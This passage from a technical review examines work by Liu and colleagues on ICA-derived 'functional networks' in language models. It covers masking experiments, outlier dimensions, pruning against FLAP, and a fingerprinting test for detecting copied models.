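| Question answering (SQuAD) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.13 |

The effect ranges from modest to large, depending on the task. On film review classification, which has only two possible answers, the masked model does little better than guessing.

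Liu and colleagues tested Qwen and ChatGLM with prompts instead of fine-tuning. Masking the networks reduced most scores to zero or nearly zero. Qwen's accuracy on film reviews fell from 0.844 to 0. Guessing would give about 0.5, so the model must have stopped producing recognisable answers. The networks seem necessary for generating text at all, so the result is little evidence that they have specific functions.

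ChatGLM's summaries of a news article support this. It still wrote a coherent summary when a random 15% of its neurons were masked, but masking single networks made some outputs meaningless, such as "I apologize for the thul in the OPEN thread." However, masking the largest network, with 4,016 neurons, left the summary mostly correct. Six of ChatGLM's 10 networks contain more than 2% of its neurons, so the figure of under 2% does not hold for every model.

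### Could a few extreme coordinates explain the damage?

Masking the same number of random neurons does not control for the size of their outputs. If 15 neurons have outputs 50 times as large as the others, setting them to zero changes the squared length of the MLP outputs as much as zeroing 37,500 ordinary neurons (15 × 50²), four times as many as GPT-2 has. The most informative control would be to mask an equal number of high-variance neurons, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

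Research on outlier dimensions suggests that this control could change the conclusion. Kovaleva and colleagues switched off a few coordinates with unusually large normalisation weights in all layers of BERT-like models. In RoBERTa, disabling two such coordinates raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, from 1.99 to 7.85, while disabling two random ones raised it only to 2.00. They report a similar effect in the output transformation of GPT-2's MLP, where Liu and colleagues take their neurons.

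The number of outliers in GPT-2 also fits. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) counts six outlier dimensions in GPT-2 before fine-tuning and eight afterwards, when their variance is much larger. Eight dimensions in each of 12 layers would make 96 neurons, which is within the range of 58 to 213 neurons that the 10 networks together contain, depending on the task. The networks for news topics also overlap heavily. Their sizes add up to 366, but Liu and colleagues count only 86 different neurons in 10 networks for this task. If both figures come from the same decomposition, the average neuron belongs to about four networks.

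Outlier dimensions could also explain why networks recur across unrelated texts. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) links these dimensions in BERT-like models to how often tokens occur, and *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) finds that outlier dimensions in newer models favour frequent tokens. Every text mixes common and rare tokens, so dimensions that track frequency would vary together in every text.

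This explanation is plausible but unproven. Masking a random 15% of neurons does little harm, even though it removes about five of the 36 in the news network whose masking does the most damage. The damage therefore seems to require removing most of the 36 at once. That could be because they work as a group, or because many of them are the same coordinate in different layers. Outliers also hold less of the variance in recent models than one might expect. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest dimension accounts for about 9% of the variance in hidden states on average, and the five largest for about 19%. Leaving the outlier coordinates out of each network and masking only the remaining neurons would test the explanation directly.

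### Is a tenth of the neurons enough?

Liu and colleagues also did the reverse, keeping the neurons in the networks and masking all others. With only 10 networks, the models mostly failed. Increasing the number of networks, up to 512, kept more neurons and returned performance to normal. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the neurons are enough for acceptable performance.

GPT-2 keeps its full performance with less than a tenth of its neurons on only two of the eight tasks. On duplicate questions, 865 neurons (9.4%) reach an accuracy of 0.877, compared with 0.876 for the full model, and on paraphrases 759 neurons (8.2%) are enough. To come within about 0.001 of the full model's score, GPT-2 needs 13% of its neurons for entailment, 17% for news topics and 34% for matching questions to answers. Qwen and ChatGLM both score exactly 0.6913 on the acceptability task with 64 or more networks.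 A model would get the same score by calling every sentence acceptable, so this result doesn't show that the networks preserve an ability.

Computation would also fall by less than 90%. Removing an output coordinate removes part of the MLP's second matrix, but the first matrix and all the hidden units remain. A model that needed only a tenth of the output coordinates would still keep more than half of its MLP weights. There is no comparison with an equally large set of high-variance neurons, so it is unclear whether ICA is needed to choose which neurons to keep.

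### Pruning with functional networks

The group's pruning paper, *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that comparison. The group took neurons from inside the MLP, so removing one does shrink both sides of the module. They scaled each neuron's signal to the same variance, which keeps large outputs from dominating the components. They ran ICA separately on each layer, extracted 128 networks from every group of 40 text samples, and combined the networks from 3,200 samples to decide which neurons to keep.

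One of their competitors was FLAP, a pruning method that ranks neurons by how much their activity fluctuates. The table compares the two without FLAP's optional correction for the removed neurons. Accuracy is the average over six tasks, and lower perplexity is better:

| Model | Share removed | Accuracy, FLAP | Accuracy, ICA | Perplexity, FLAP | Perplexity, ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 20% | 52.8% | 54.2% | 16.7 | 16.4 |
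| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 20% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 18.3 | 18.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 30% | 49.9% | 50.0% | 24.8 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat | 30% | 50.0% | 48.8% | 29.5 | 29.0 |

ICA and FLAP perform nearly equally. With the correction added to both, ICA has lower perplexity when 20% is removed, and FLAP does when 30% is removed. FLAP's simple measure of fluctuation therefore selects neurons about as well as ICA does, at least for pruning. Liu and colleagues describe their ICA method as better than the state of the art, and it clearly beats several methods other than FLAP.

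### Recognising copied models

*FNF*, short for Functional Network Fingerprint, uses the networks to test whether one model derives from another. It relies on CanICA, a spatial form of ICA from brain imaging. Spatial ICA turns the data matrix on its side, so that each neuron is a data point and the components are maps over neurons that are as independent as possible. This is the form at issue in the dispute over whether ICA of brain scans selects for independence or sparsity. The neurons are now the coordinates of a transformer block's output, and the test works as follows:

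1. Run both models on the same 10 encyclopedia passages.
2. Use CanICA to extract 64 networks from each model.
3. For each network, average the activity of its neurons at every token, which gives one curve per passage.
4. Compute the rank correlation between every curve from one model and every curve from the other, and average it over the passages.
5. Take the largest of the 64 × 64 = 4,096 averages as the score.

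The scores were as follows:

| Relation between the models | Pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned from the other or from the same base model | 6 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| Half of the parameters removed | 8 | 0.50 to 0.97 |
| Merged model and one of its sources | 3 | 0.84 to 0.96 |
| Neurons reordered or rescaled | 6 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Layers added, followed by further changes in some cases | 3 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
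| Same family, different size or version | 4 | 0.46 to 0.58 |
| Different family, or retrained from scratch | 7 | 0.17 to 0.38 |

Liu and colleagues report no accuracy or error rate, but a cutoff of 0.42 would sort all 37 pairs correctly. The fingerprint was still detectable even after fine-tuning on 700 billion tokens, with a score of 0.83. An existing method based on the similarity of activations did worse, giving the unrelated ChatGLM2-6B and LLaMA3-8B a score of 0.91, but Mistral-7B and its enlarged descendant SOLAR-10.7B only 0.32.

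Seven unrelated pairs are too few to estimate how often the test would wrongly flag unrelated models as related. Even if the pairs were independent, seven correct results would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 35%. The cutoff also depends on the number of networks per model, because the score is a maximum over pairs of networks and tends to rise with more pairs. Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA3-8B scored 0.20 with 10 networks per model and 0.38 with 64.

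A score in the middle range doesn't establish copying either. Mistral-7B and SOLAR, which inherited its weights, scored 0.574, almost the same as the 0.575 for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, two generations from one developer. Shared training data or a shared tokenizer could raise the score without any reuse of weights. Different tokenizers split a passage into different numbers of tokens, and Liu and colleagues do not explain how they align the two curves in that case. Poor alignment would lower the scores of unrelated models for reasons unconnected to their networks.

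In another experiment, Liu and colleagues applied the 64 networks of LLaMA2-7B-chat directly to other models with the same architecture and averaged the correlations instead of taking a maximum. The four fine-tuned relatives scored between 0.32 and 0.89, and the two models trained from scratch scored almost exactly zero. These scores separate the groups well, but random sets of coordinates might do the same, because fine-tuning tends to leave most coordinates with similar activity. Testing random sets would show whether ICA contributes anything when the neurons are still in their original order.

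ICA should help most when someone has reordered the neurons to hide a copy, since reordering changes their positions but not which of them are active together. Rotating the residual stream would be a harder test, which Liu and colleagues did not try. In models such as LLaMA, such a rotation need not change the output if the normalisation weights are first folded into the neighbouring matrices. A rotation mixes all the coordinates, so maps concentrated on a few neurons would become nearly Gaussian and spatial ICA would find little. ICA over tokens, which the group used in its first study, could still recover the same scores, as it did for word vectors after a random distortion.
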